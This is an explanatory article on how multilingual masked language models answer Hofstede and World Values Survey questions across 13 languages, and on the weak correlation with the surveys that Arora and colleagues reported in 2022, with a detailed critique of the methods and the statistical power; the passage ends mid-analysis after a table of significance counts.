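# Cross-cultural value differences in multilingual language models and their weak correlation with value surveys

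## What value surveys measure and what multilingual models learn from

Language models trained on text in many languages answer questions about values differently depending on the language of the question. Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, tested three such models in 13 languages on questions from two international value surveys. The differences in the models' answers across languages correlated only weakly with the differences the surveys found between the countries where people speak those languages.

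A value survey is a questionnaire that researchers give to samples of people in many countries to compare what those people consider important or right. The 2022 study examines multilingual pretrained models, which are neural networks that each learned from text in many languages and were not trained to follow instructions.

### Values

Arora and colleagues use the psychologist Milton Rokeach's definition of values as "core conceptions of the desirable within every individual and society". A value in this sense is a lasting belief about what matters that guides many different actions. An example is the belief that time with family matters more than a promotion. They distinguish values from moral judgements, which declare a particular person's or group's conduct right or wrong.

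The questionnaires do not strictly separate values from moral judgements. Respondents to the World Values Survey, one of the two surveys, rate how justifiable homosexuality and abortion are on a ten-point scale, according to the question list in the University of Denver's *World Value Survey Data*. Most readers would call these ratings moral judgements. In practice, "values" in this research means whatever the survey questions cover.

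Geert Hofstede, the Dutch researcher who created the other survey, thought of values as strong feelings with a plus and a minus pole, such as clean and dirty or decent and indecent. In *The concept of culture*, an account of his work published by BBVA OpenMind, he argues that children acquire most of their values before the age of ten and without noticing. Values therefore can't be observed directly, so researchers infer them from what people do, including how they answer questionnaires. Hofstede adds that these answers should not always be taken literally. This caution applies more strongly to a language model, which had no childhood in which to acquire values and answers a questionnaire only because a researcher gives it one.

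### Hofstede's six dimensions

Hofstede started from more than 100,000 questionnaires that employees of IBM subsidiaries in 40 countries had filled in around 1970. Hofstede (2013), *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies*, explains that a single company suited the purpose because the respondents had the same employer and worked in the same seven occupational categories, so they were similar in most respects other than nationality. He first compared individuals but gave that up after what he calls a long struggle. The data began to make sense when he compared the average answers of whole countries.

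Geert Hofstede's 1980 book *Culture's Consequences* scored countries on four dimensions: power distance, individualism, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. Long-term orientation was added later, based on a survey that Michael Harris Bond ran from Hong Kong, followed by indulgence. Scores range from roughly 0 to 100 and cover 76 to 93 countries, depending on the dimension.

Researchers who want to repeat the measurement use the Values Survey Module (VSM), a form with 24 questions on values, four for each dimension. Respondents answer each question on a scale from 1 to 5. The sample questions below, slightly shortened, come from Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013).

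| Dimension | What a high country score stands for | Sample question | Answer that raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Less powerful people expect and accept that power is unequal | How often are subordinates afraid to contradict their boss? | Always |
| Individualism | People look after themselves and their immediate families only | In an ideal job, how important is sufficient time for your personal or home life? | Very important |
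| Masculinity | A preference for achievement, assertiveness and material reward | In an ideal job, how important are chances for promotion? | Very important |
| Uncertainty avoidance | People feel uncomfortable in uncertain and ambiguous situations | How often do you feel nervous or tense? | Always |
| Long-term orientation | Thrift and effort now, for the sake of the future | How important is thrift to you? | Very important |
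| Indulgence | People may freely satisfy their wish for enjoyment and fun | How important is keeping time free for fun? | Very important |

A fixed formula turns the four average answers into a country score. For power distance it is

PDI = 35 × (m07 − m02) + 25 × (m20 − m23) + C

where m07 is a country's average answer to question 7, and so on. C is a constant that makes no difference to comparisons between countries. Questions 7 and 2 concern an ideal job: how important is it that your boss consults you, and how important is it to have a boss you can respect? Since 1 means "of utmost importance" and 5 "of very little or no importance", the first bracket grows when people care less about being consulted than about respecting the boss. Question 20 is the one in the table, with 5 for "always". Question 23 is the statement that a structure in which some subordinates have two bosses "should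 be avoided at all cost", with 1 for strong agreement. A country with averages of 2.5, 2.0, 3.5 and 2.5 on questions 7, 2, 20 and 23 gets 35 × 0.5 + 25 × 1.0 = 42.5, plus the constant. Because the formula subtracts one importance rating from another, a population that calls everything important gains nothing by it.

The scores describe countries, not individuals. Two questions whose averages are correlated across countries may show no correlation across individuals, or even the opposite one, and Hofstede regards applying a country's score to its inhabitants as a common error. Arora and colleagues stay at the country level by treating a model questioned in one language as if it were a country, with the model's single answer in place of a country's average. They also use the VSM's formulas, although Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, doubt that the current version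 measures its dimensions reliably.

### The World Values Survey

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart started the World Values Survey (WVS) in 1981. Hofstede surveyed one company's staff, whereas the WVS uses opinion polling methods to sample the adult population. It covers over 120 countries with almost 90 percent of the world's people, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*. The International Household Survey Network's data catalogue lists the first six waves as 1981–1984, 1990–1994, 1995–1998, 1999–2004, 2005–2009 and 2010–2014. Wave 7 ran from 2017 to 2022 and surveyed more than 80,000 people in 64 countries and societies. Arora and colleagues used an earlier release of Wave 7, which they describe as covering 57 countries. The eighth wave began in January 2024.

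The questions of wave 7 fall into 13 categories:

- social values, attitudes and stereotypes
- happiness and well-being
- social capital, trust and membership of organisations
- economic values
- corruption
- migration
- security
- the postmaterialist index
- science and technology
- religious values
- ethical values and norms
- political interest and participation
- political culture and regimes

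Some WVS questions fit poorly with Rokeach's definition of values as "conceptions of the desirable". Whether a respondent has gone without cash income in the past year, or sees drugs sold in the street, depends on circumstances at least as much as on values. The WVS also publishes results for each question without a formula for combining them into a few official scores, so anyone comparing a model with the survey has to decide how to group the answers.

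The best-known summary of the World Values Survey is a map on which Inglehart and a colleague, Christian Welzel, placed each society along two axes. They derived the axes from ten questions, including ones on abortion, homosexuality and national pride, using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions whose country averages move together. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and, according to the survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), shows how large a role religious doctrine has in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and shows how far people plan their lives independently of obligations to kin. Egypt, Morocco and Qatar lie towards the traditional and survival ends, while Sweden, Denmark and Norway lie towards the secular-rational and self-expression ends.

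According to *Exploring the Unknown* (2011), Inglehart found that the two axes accounted for over half of the variation between countries on more than twenty basic questions in the 1990–1991 surveys, and the same axes appeared in the 1995–1998 data, after 23 more countries had joined. Arora and colleagues used the question categories instead of the map.

### What the models learn from

The three models, mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, are masked language models. They are trained on text alone, without labels marking sentences as true or as typical of a country. During training, a program hides some of the words in a passage, and the model uses the words on both sides of each gap to compute a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. These predictions are close to random at first. If the hidden word in "She poured the tea into a ___" is "cup", the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters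 slightly so that "cup" would get a higher probability next time. After many such adjustments, the probabilities reflect which words people tend to write in which contexts.

A model of this kind cannot hold a conversation, so a researcher can rewrite survey questions as sentences for it to complete, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___". The model assigns one probability to "important" and another to "unimportant", and the researcher compares the two to get its answer.

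Google trained mBERT on Wikipedia articles in the 102 languages with the most articles. The model learned to fill in missing words and to judge whether one sentence follows another. Facebook trained XLM on Wikipedia in 100 languages, using only the missing-word task and a different way of selecting and cutting the text. For its successor, XLM-R, Facebook used 2.5 terabytes of filtered text in 100 languages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

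Languages contribute very unequal amounts of text. Among the 13 languages Arora and colleagues chose, German had about 2.7 million Wikipedia articles in March 2022, some 62 times as many as Tagalog, which had about 43,000. Vietnamese had about 1.3 million and Bengali about 120,000.

One network with one set of parameters processes all of these languages, and it could keep their cultural associations separate or mix them. The words around a gap reveal the language, so the network can learn one set of associations for Turkish sentences and another for Korean ones. The training task doesn't reward it for making "important" equally likely in both. But the number of parameters is fixed, and a network that reuses for Tagalog what it has learned from larger languages will fill Tagalog gaps better than one that learns only from the 43,000 Tagalog articles. Researchers call this reuse cross-lingual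 transfer and usually welcome it. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026), a review of more than 50 papers, lists the make-up of the training text, shared vocabulary and shared script among the factors that predict how well transfer works. Associations about bosses, God or neighbours could transfer in the same way. If they do, a model's answers in Tagalog may reflect German or English writers more than Filipino ones.

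The training task does not determine which of the two happens, or in what proportion. Bagheri Nezhad reads the literature as showing that fluency in a language and competence in its speakers' culture often diverge, which is at least a reason not to treat fluency as evidence of cultural competence.

### Why a match seemed likely

Arora and colleagues expected closer agreement between the models and value surveys than they found, and called the result "unexpected". They reasoned that people express their values in the words they choose, as sociolinguists have long argued, and that language models learn the associations in their training text, including unwanted ones. Earlier studies had found gender bias and other social biases in language models. A model trained on a lot of Romanian text should therefore have learned something of what Romanian writers approve of.

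Earlier research had also shown cultural differences between the language editions of Wikipedia, a source of training text, and a 2010 study had analysed the site's communities using Hofstede's theory. Arora and colleagues chose languages whose speakers live mostly in one country or region, so that each language would correspond closely to a place. Their list therefore includes Greek and Korean but not English, Spanish or Arabic.

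The argument is reasonable, but it depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the people who write the text hold roughly the same values as the people who answer the survey. The editors of a Wikipedia edition, however, are a small group that does not represent a population, as the 2022 paper acknowledges. The second is that those values affect what the researcher measures, which is the odds of "important" against "unimportant" at the end of a given sentence. Those odds also depend on other things, such as how common each word is in the language. People in a society could also care a great deal about thrift but seldom write that it is important.

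### Comparing two rankings

A model's scores and a survey's scores have no common unit, so Arora and colleagues compared how the countries ranked on each, using Spearman correlation. It measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 when they are identical to −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. A value near 0 means that a country's place in one ranking is little help in predicting its place in the other.

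Four countries are enough to show the calculation. The survey column lists Hofstede's power distance scores as reprinted in LibreTexts' *Hofstedes dimensions of culture theory*. Scores can exceed 100 for countries added after Hofstede fixed the scale. The model column lists the scores that Arora and colleagues computed from XLM-R's answers in each country's language.

| Country | Hofstede score | Rank | XLM-R score | Rank | Difference in rank, squared |
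|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 104 | 1 | 35.84 | 3 | 4 |
| Philippines | 94 | 2 | 69.97 | 2 | 0 |
| South Korea | 60 | 3 | 86.41 | 1 | 4 |
| Germany | 35 | 4 | −57.78 | 4 | 0 |

With n countries and no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of the squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

which gives 1 − 6 × 8 / (4 × 15) = 0.2. The size of the scores plays no part. Germany's −57.78 could be 30 and the result would be the same.

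Ranks have another advantage when comparing web text from the 2010s with IBM questionnaires from around 1970. Hofstede maintains that the order of countries on his dimensions has stayed quite stable since then. The World Values Survey reports much the same about its map, where countries keep their relative positions while most populations drift towards secular and self-expression values. If they are right, the age of the questionnaires matters less for comparing ranks than for comparing absolute scores.

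With only four countries, however, removing one can change the correlation greatly. Without Germany, the other three are in opposite orders in the two lists, and the correlation drops from 0.2 to −1. Over all 13 countries in the study, XLM-R's correlation with Hofstede on power distance is −0.11.

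## The 2022 study that put survey questions to three multilingual models

Arora and colleagues posted their paper in March 2022, and the final version appeared in May 2023 in the proceedings of a Dubrovnik workshop on cross-cultural questions in language technology. They found, roughly, that a model's answers to value questions differ between languages, that the three models sometimes show the same differences, and that those differences don't match the ones in the value surveys.

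### Rewriting the questionnaires

The researchers rewrote all 24 value questions of the VSM and 238 questions of the WVS as probes, which are sentences with one hidden word, and gave each probe two opposite answer words. They left out two of the 13 WVS categories.

Converting a survey question into a probe loses some of its content. In the probe "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___", the words "important" and "unimportant" replace the five degrees of importance on Geert Hofstede BV's form. The probe also doesn't mention an ideal job or a person choosing one. Respondents report on their own lives, whereas the model's probabilities estimate which word a writer would use at that point in a sentence. The two may be close for job preferences, but they are further apart for a question like how often you feel nervous or tense, because people who never feel nervous have little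 reason to write about it.

### Translating the probes into 13 languages

The researchers used machine translation on the complete English probes and hid the answer word only afterwards. This order matters in languages where adjectives change form to match the noun. Romanian uses "important" with a masculine noun and "importantă" with a feminine one, and a translation system needs the whole sentence to produce the right form.

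Native speakers then rated a sample of the translations in six of the languages. The average ratings were 4.73 out of 5 for preserving the meaning and 4.64 for grammar. These scores make it unlikely that garbled sentences explain the results in those six languages, but nobody rated the translations in the other seven. The ratings also don't measure whether the two answer words are equally natural in the gap, which matters a lot because the method compares their probabilities.

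Each language stood for one country:

| Language | Country | Language | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | Bangladesh | Romanian | Romania |
| German | Germany | Serbian | Serbia |
| Greek | Greece | Tagalog | Philippines |
| Indonesian | Indonesia | Turkish | Turkey |
| Korean | South Korea | Urdu | Pakistan |
| Malay | Malaysia | Vietnamese | Vietnam |
| Persian | Iran | | |

Some of these languages fit their paired countries better than others. Almost everyone who writes Vietnamese or Turkish online has ties to the country listed for that language. But Bengali has close to 100 million speakers in India, and German is also the main language of Austria and most of Switzerland. In Pakistan, fewer than one person in ten grew up speaking Urdu, although many more use it as a second language.

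### Reading off an answer

Suppose a model gives "important" a probability of 0.02 in the gap about home life and "unimportant" a probability of 0.001. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) The log-probability difference is

ln 0.02 − ln 0.001 = ln 20 ≈ 3.0

so the model's answer to this question in this language is 3.0. If the two probabilities changed places, the answer would be −3.0, and if they were equal it would be 0. Each extra unit means that the odds of "important" against "unimportant" have grown by a factor of about 2.7.

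The remaining probability, 0.979 in this case, is spread over the rest of the vocabulary and does not affect the score. A model that gave the two words probabilities of 0.00002 and 0.000001 would also score 3.0, although both words would be very unlikely in that position. The score therefore measures only how likely one of the researchers' two chosen words is relative to the other, and the model might have completed the sentence quite differently.

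With this method, the same sentence always gives the same two probabilities. This is a clear advantage over generated text, which varies from one run to the next and which someone has to interpret.

### Hofstede's formulas with log-probabilities in them

For the Hofstede comparison, the researchers combined the answers into six scores using the formulas in the VSM manual. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) also apply these formulas to a language model. The table leaves out the constant at the end of each formula. *CulFiT* (2025), a paper on training models to be more culturally aware, explains that researchers use this constant to move scores into the range from 0 to 100 or to tie new data to Hofstede's old scores.

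| Dimension | Formula | Answer scales inside the brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 35 × (m07 − m02) + 25 × (m20 − m23) | same in the first; never–always and agree–disagree in the second |
| Individualism | 35 × (m04 − m01) + 35 × (m09 − m06) | same in both |
| Masculinity | 35 × (m05 − m03) + 35 × (m08 − m10) | same in both |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 40 × (m18 − m15) + 25 × (m21 − m24) | good–poor and always–never in the first; same in the second |
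| Long-term orientation | 40 × (m13 − m14) + 25 × (m19 − m22) | same in the first; proud–not proud and agree–disagree in the second |
| Indulgence | 35 × (m12 − m11) + 40 × (m17 − m16) | same in both |

The question about home life belongs to individualism. The other three ask about security of employment (4), interesting work (6) and a job that family and friends respect (9). Suppose the model's answers are 3.0 for home life, 2.2 for security, 1.5 for interesting work and 0.9 for a respected job. Then

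35 × (2.2 − 3.0) + 35 × (0.9 − 1.5) = −28 − 21 = −49

Now take a population with similar priorities, whose average answers on the form are 1.5 for home life, 2.0 for security, 1.8 for interesting work and 2.4 for a respected job. It gets

35 × (2.0 − 1.5) + 35 × (2.4 − 1.8) = 17.5 + 21 = 38.5

The population and the model both put home life ahead of security and interesting work ahead of a respected job, which counts as individualist. But the population scores high on individualism and the model scores low, because smaller numbers mean more importance on the survey form, while larger numbers mean more importance in the model's log-probability differences.

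In the example probes that Arora and colleagues print, the word that counts positively belongs at the low end of the VSM scale. If the remaining probes follow the same pattern, applying the formulas to the unchanged scores would reverse five of the six dimensions, because 23 of the 24 questions give 1 to the stronger answer. The exception is question 20, on subordinates who are afraid to contradict their boss, where 1 is "never" and 5 is "always", so its score already points in the right direction. This question belongs to power distance, so that dimension would be only partly reversed, which is worse than a full reversal. Putting a minus sign in front of every score except the one for question 20 before applying the formulas would solve the problem.

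For the other five, a reversal changes the sign of a correlation with the survey but not its size, so 0.3 becomes −0.3 and a correlation too small to be significant remains so. The reversal doesn't affect the agreement between two models, because it reverses both rankings.

The same list of examples has a second mismatch. It gives one probe for each of the six Hofstede dimensions, but according to the VSM formulas, every probe is listed under the wrong dimension. This may only be a labelling error in the table, since the formulas in the paper's appendix are correct. If the scoring program used the same labels, however, the scores combined unrelated questions, and the Hofstede half of the comparison would be weak evidence about the models. The WVS half doesn't use such formulas.

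Average survey answers lie between 1 and 5, and two countries' averages seldom differ by more than about a point, but log-probability differences have no limits. XLM-R's power distance scores for Germany and South Korea, −57.78 and 86.41, are 144 points apart. If a single question with a weight of 35 caused that gap, the odds of its two answer words would have to differ by a factor of about 60 between German and Korean. Two words can easily differ that much in how common they are, so one awkward translation can determine a country's rank.

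Later models allow a neater solution than the masked models of 2022, which were asked to fill a one-word gap. Asseri and Asseri studied JEV, a model from the company TypeSafe AI that gives a probability for every answer option and generates no text. They multiplied each option's number by its probability and added up the results. If options 1 to 5 have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the expected answer is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.8. This result is on the scale the formulas were made for, with high and low the right way round.

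### What the researchers found

Thirteen countries form 78 pairs. On the WVS questions, 42 to 51 percent of the pairs (about 33 to 40) differed significantly, depending on the model. On the Hofstede questions, 0 to 10 percent did, or at most eight pairs. At a significance threshold of 5 percent, chance alone would make about four pairs look different. The WVS probes therefore provide plenty of evidence that the models' answers depend on the language, but the Hofstede probes provide hardly any. One reason may be that small differences are easier to detect with the 238 WVS questions than with the 24 Hofstede questions.

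The three models' rankings agreed on some subjects and conflicted on others. Across the WVS categories, the correlation between two models' rankings ranged from −0.31 on religious values to 0.83 on security. On the Hofstede dimensions, the lowest correlation was −0.41, for masculinity.

The result for religion is surprising. The 13 countries include Pakistan, Iran and Bangladesh as well as Germany, and few survey subjects separate them more clearly. If two models had both learned how religious these societies are, their rankings should be similar. Instead, the correlation was −0.31, which means that countries ranked higher by one model tended to be ranked lower by the other.

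In the main tables, none of the three models correlates significantly with either survey. With 13 countries, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.56 in either direction to pass the usual 5 percent test, so the study could have missed moderate agreement. Arora and colleagues also tried other ways of scoring and calculated correlations for single countries. They concluded that the models capture differences in values across cultures, but that these differences align only weakly with the surveys.

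In a study by Gerlach and Eriksson, even people's answers to the VSM correlated only weakly with the published Hofstede scores. They put 12 of the VSM questions to 22,863 people in 57 countries, most of them students, and calculated country scores for three dimensions. The correlations with the published scores were 0.17 for power distance, 0.23 for individualism and 0.28 for indulgence. These people answered the official questions, whereas the 2022 study measured models' preferences between two words. A model that reproduced the people's answers perfectly would have matched the published scores no better than they did, so it would have looked like a failure in a study of this design.

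This result fits a warning in the VSM manual, reported by Asseri and Asseri, that scores are comparable only between samples matched on everything except nationality, and that new scores are not comparable with the published ones. Comparing ranks solves part of the problem, because the unknown constants don't affect ranks, but IBM staff around 1970 and a language model trained on web text are still not matched samples.

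The WVS categories of religion and security don't have this weakness, because the survey samples the general population and the comparison doesn't use a dimension formula. The lack of a significant match in those categories is therefore harder to attribute to how the survey values were measured.

### The researchers' own explanation

Arora and colleagues look for the cause mainly in the training text, whose writers are not a representative sample of any population. They acknowledge that countries only roughly correspond to cultures, and languages only roughly to countries. They also discuss what may go wrong when people use poorly aligned models across cultures, and possible ways to bring models closer to the survey results.

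This explanation of why the models contain the wrong cultural values assumes that they contain cultural values at all. The evidence for that assumption is weaker than the conclusion suggests.

### Do different answers mean different cultures?

The case for cultural differences rests on the finding that the models' answers change with the language, but culture is only one of many things that change with it.

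The most obvious alternative explanation is word frequency. Suppose the Turkish word for "important" is far more common than its opposite, and the gap is smaller in Korean. A model that has learned nothing about anyone's values will still favour "important" more strongly in Turkish on every question with those two answers. A significance test will then probably report a difference between Turkey and South Korea. Because a masked model gives the same probabilities every time, the test can only draw on variation between questions. It is most likely to find a difference when one language's answers all shift in the same direction, as they do when the model favours one answer word.

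The Hofstede formulas remove part of this effect. All four individualism questions ask how important something is. If a model adds 2 to every answer in Turkish because it is biased toward the word "important", both numbers in each bracket rise by 2 and the score stays the same. This works for individualism, masculinity and indulgence (see the table of formulas), as long as the probes keep the questionnaire's answer scales. In the other three dimensions, one bracket compares answers from different scales, such as "always" with "agree", so the bias still affects the score.

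The WVS has no such subtraction. It contains long runs of questions with the same answer options, such as how justifiable each of a list of actions is, or how frequently various crimes occur in the neighbourhood. If a model prefers one answer word, that preference affects every question in the run. The researchers found most of the differences between languages in the WVS, and security, the category with the highest agreement between models, contains one of these runs. Models trained on similar text would share a preference for common words, so they could agree on security without having learned anything about how safe people feel in Manila or Athens. This is a conjecture, but it is compatible with the published results.

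The models often agreed more with each other than with the surveys. Another reason this agreement is weak evidence of culture is that all three received the same translated sentences, so if the Tagalog version of a question was slightly odd, it was odd for all of them. Two of the models had also learned from the same source, Wikipedia.

Even an accurate translation can cause differences between languages in a model's answers. "Unimportant" is one word in German, "unwichtig", but the normal Indonesian expression is "tidak penting", literally "not important", which doesn't fit into a gap for one word. A translator may use a rarer single word or keep both words, which the researcher must then score together. Either choice changes the probability the model gives the answer, though speakers could still rate the sentence as fully accurate and grammatical.

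A masked model's vocabulary consists of common words and word fragments, and the model splits any word that isn't in it. *DLAMA* (2023), a study of factual knowledge in such models, notes that more than 78 percent of mBERT's vocabulary is in Latin script. Greek, Bengali, Korean, Persian and Urdu share the rest with many other languages, so their words are split into fragments more often.

A word made of two fragments has two probabilities, and the method of combining them affects the score. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3, multiplying them gives 0.03, while taking their geometric mean, which is the same as averaging the logarithms, gives about 0.17. The choice shifts the log-probability difference by 1.75, or 61 points on a question with a weight of 35. It does not affect a language whose answer words are whole vocabulary entries.

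Studies have found that a model's answers can vary with the language even on factual questions. Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Multilingual LAMA*, gave mBERT sentences to complete in many languages. In Italian, mBERT tended to name Italy as the country of origin of whatever the sentence was about. Pooling the predictions from all languages raised accuracy by 6 percentage points over English alone, presumably in part because the biases of the individual languages cancelled out.

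One can also read this as support for a cultural explanation. The bias towards Italy reflects what Italians write about, and it shows that a single network can keep separate associations for separate languages. In a closer example from *DLAMA*, mBERT had to fill in a religion or worldview in 20 languages, and its predictions in some languages leaned heavily towards one wrong answer that was culturally related to the language. So some of what mBERT learned from each language is related to where its speakers live.

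Even so, a model can learn that Italian text often mentions Italy, and that text from a mostly Muslim country often mentions Islam, without learning how important religion is to anyone. An encyclopedia article on a mosque mentions the religion but usually not whether people should practise it. The negative correlation between two models on religious values would make sense if they had learned the subject matter but not the attitudes.

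A country's language is also not always the best one for eliciting what a model has learned about that country. *GeoMLAMA* (2022) tested models on everyday knowledge about the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya, with probes in English, Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Swahili. mBERT did best on the United States in Persian, on China in Swahili, on India in English, on Iran in Persian and on Kenya in Chinese. Iran was the only country for which its own main language worked best, although English has official status in India. The probes named the country and tested facts, so the result doesn't transfer directly to values, but it is a reason not to assume that Korean sentences elicit what a model has learned about South Korea.

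### The missing control

Arora and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with sentences unrelated to values, which would be the simplest way to find out how much of the difference comes from the words. One such sentence could be "The colour of the second wire is ___", with "important" and "unimportant" as the options again. Germans and Filipinos have no cultural reason to answer it differently. If 45 percent of the country pairs also differed on a few hundred such sentences, the 42 to 51 percent on the WVS would no longer be evidence of culture. If only about 5 percent differed, word frequency and fragments would be poor explanations, and a cultural one would become much more plausible.

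Kurita and colleagues had already published a correction that works on each sentence, in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019). They wanted to measure whether BERT, the English-language relative of mBERT, associates programmers with men. They took the probability of "he" at the start of "___ is a programmer" and divided it by the probability of "he" at the start of "___ is a ___", where "programmer" was also hidden. The ratio shows how much the word "programmer" changes the probability of "he", apart from BERT's general tendency to predict "he".

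The same correction can be applied to the probe about home life. Suppose that when the words about home life are hidden, "important" has a probability of 0.01 and "unimportant" has one of 0.0005. Their ratio is 20, the same as in the full sentence, so the corrected score is ln 20 − ln 20 = 0. The original score of 3.0 would then reflect only the model's general tendency to give "important" a higher probability. If the ratio without the subject were 5, the corrected score would be ln 20 − ln 5 ≈ 1.4, which could reflect what people write about home life.

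This correction removes a general preference for a word, but not the effect of a translation that changes the emphasis of a particular sentence. To check for that effect, a researcher would need several wordings of each question in each language, to see whether two Turkish versions differ less from each other than from a Korean one.

Work on newer models shows that the size of a difference is a poor guide to its cause. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) compared prompts for GPT-4o or Claude that described a person's demographic background with prompts that contained irrelevant information. The irrelevant information also changed the models' ratings substantially, in some cases more than the demographic details did, but the effects of the demographic details were more systematic. This suggests looking at the pattern of the differences in the 2022 study rather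 than their size, and the study's only test of that pattern is the correlation with the surveys.

The study pairs languages and countries one to one, so it can't distinguish the effect of Korean from the effect of South Korea. German answers from Austria wouldn't help, because a bare German sentence doesn't indicate to a masked model which country it comes from. Arora and colleagues chose languages tied to a single country to make the match with the surveys as clean as possible, but this ruled out the comparisons that could separate language from culture.

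*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (September 2026) independently varied the society named in the prompt and the prompt's language, combining each of four societies with each of four languages. Answers varied more between societies when the prompts were in local languages than when they were in English. In two of the four models, this additional variation followed the surveyed differences more closely than the answers to English prompts had, but in the other two it did not.

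## What a correlation across thirteen countries can show

The 2022 paper concludes that the models' differences align only weakly with the value surveys. This conclusion rests on the 51 correlations in the main tables, each computed from 13 countries. The true agreement may be small, or the study may have been too small to measure it. Arora and colleagues hint at the second explanation when they write that, for the Hofstede dimensions, the lack of significant results is unsurprising with such a small sample.

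### How far chance can move a correlation

Imagine a large pool of countries in which a model's ranking and a survey's ranking have some true correlation, and many researchers who each pick 13 countries from it at random. Each of them would get a somewhat different correlation. The spread of their results is awkward to calculate directly, because it is lopsided when the true correlation is far from zero. Someone who ought to find 0.9 can end up far too low but at most 0.1 too high. The statistician Ronald Fisher solved this by converting each correlation r to another scale:

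z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On the z scale, the researchers' results roughly follow a normal curve centered on the true value, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3). For 13 countries, this is 1/√10, or about 0.316, so about 95 percent of the results lie within 0.62 (1.96 standard deviations) of the true value.

If the true correlation is zero, 95 percent of results have a z between −0.62 and 0.62, which corresponds to a correlation between −0.55 and 0.55. Only a correlation outside this range is significant at the 5 percent level. This approximation is close to the exact threshold for 13 cases, which the University of York's table *Upper Critical Values of Spearman’s Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* gives as 0.560.

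The same 0.62 gives the interval around an observed correlation. A correlation of 0.2 has a z of 0.203. Subtracting and adding 0.62 gives −0.417 and 0.823, which convert back to correlations of −0.39 and 0.68. An observed 0.2 is therefore compatible with anything from a moderate negative correlation to a fairly strong positive one. The highest correlation in the main tables is 0.50, for mBERT on the WVS questions about science and technology, and its interval runs from −0.07 to 0.82.

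About five out of six studies like this one would miss a modest match, meaning a true correlation of 0.3. That correlation has a z of 0.310, and a result has to exceed 0.620 to be significant. The difference is 0.98 standard deviations, and a normal variable lands at least that far above its mean about 16 percent of the time.

For a study to detect a true correlation of 0.3 four times in five, the true z of 0.310 must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations above zero. The 0.84 is used because a normal variable falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean one time in five. The standard deviation must then be 0.310/2.80 = 0.111, so √(n − 3) is about 9.05 and n is 85 countries. MRC CBU's *Table of sample sizes required* gives a rule of thumb, 8 divided by the square of the correlation, which yields 89.

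| True correlation | Chance of a significant result with 13 countries | Countries needed for an 80 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16% | 85 |
| 0.4 | 27% | 47 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 30 |
| 0.7 | 78% | 14 |

No single wave of the WVS covers 85 countries. Wave 7 has 66 countries and territories in GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, which reaches 92 by adding data from the European Values Study. Even the joint file wouldn't provide 85 countries for a study that gives each country its own language, because interviewers used only Spanish in 13 of the 92 places and only Arabic in seven. A masked model prompted in Spanish produces one set of answers for all 13.

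These figures are approximations, and most of the simplifications make the study look more informative than it was. Fisher's formula is meant for correlations between normally distributed measurements, not ranks. *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations* (Bonett and Wright, 2000) proposes an improved standard error for Spearman correlations. More seriously, the formula assumes 13 independent cases, but Arora and colleagues did not pick their countries at random, and several are neighbours or share a history. Malaysia and Indonesia have closely related national languages, and Pakistan and Bangladesh were one state until 1971.

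In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) found that geographic closeness and shared cultural ancestry often explain over half of the variation between countries in values and economic development. They then simulated 236 nations with pairs of unrelated variables. When both variables clustered strongly by region, ordinary regression produced false positives in up to 77 percent of the simulations, instead of the expected 5 percent. They also reanalysed twelve published correlations between countries and found that half were compatible with no association. The 13 countries of the 2022 study therefore probably carry less information than 13 independent ones, and the interval from −0.39 to 0.68 is too narrow.

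### The averages are close to zero

A single correlation from 13 countries says little, but the WVS comparison has 11 for each model. If the models had learned a modest amount about each subject, the individual figures would jump about but their average would be clearly positive. Averaging the published figures gives this:

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Positive categories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
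| mBERT | −0.34 (social values) | 0.50 (science) | 9 of 11 | 0.15 |
| XLM | −0.30 (social values) | 0.37 (happiness) | 8 of 11 | 0.06 |
| XLM-R | −0.38 (social capital) | 0.21 (migration) | 7 of 11 | −0.01 |

"Weak" is a generous description of these averages. For XLM and XLM-R, "none" would do as well.

The averages are also more precise than the single correlations, though how much more is unclear. If the 11 categories were independent, mBERT's average would have an interval from about −0.04 to 0.33. The true interval is wider because the categories share the same countries and model. In the worst case, the categories all measure the same thing and averaging adds no precision. Even then, a true correlation of 0.7 would produce a figure as low as mBERT's 0.15 in only about one in 80 studies, while a true correlation of 0.3 would do so in nearly one in three. The WVS results therefore make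 a strong match across all subjects very unlikely, but they are consistent with a modest one.

The corresponding averages for the Hofstede dimensions mean little, because of the reversed scales.

### Scoring with one answer word

Arora and colleagues also checked whether subtracting one log-probability from the other had hidden a match. They repeated both comparisons using only the positive answer word, such as "important", then only its opposite, such as "unimportant". The original scoring and these two alternatives each give 33 correlations with the WVS and 18 with Hofstede's scores, for a total of 153. The table counts those that the paper marks as significant.

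| Scoring | WVS (33 correlations) | Hofstede (18 correlations) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two words | 0 | 0 |
| Positive word only | 1 | 0 |
| Opposite word only | 2 | 4 |

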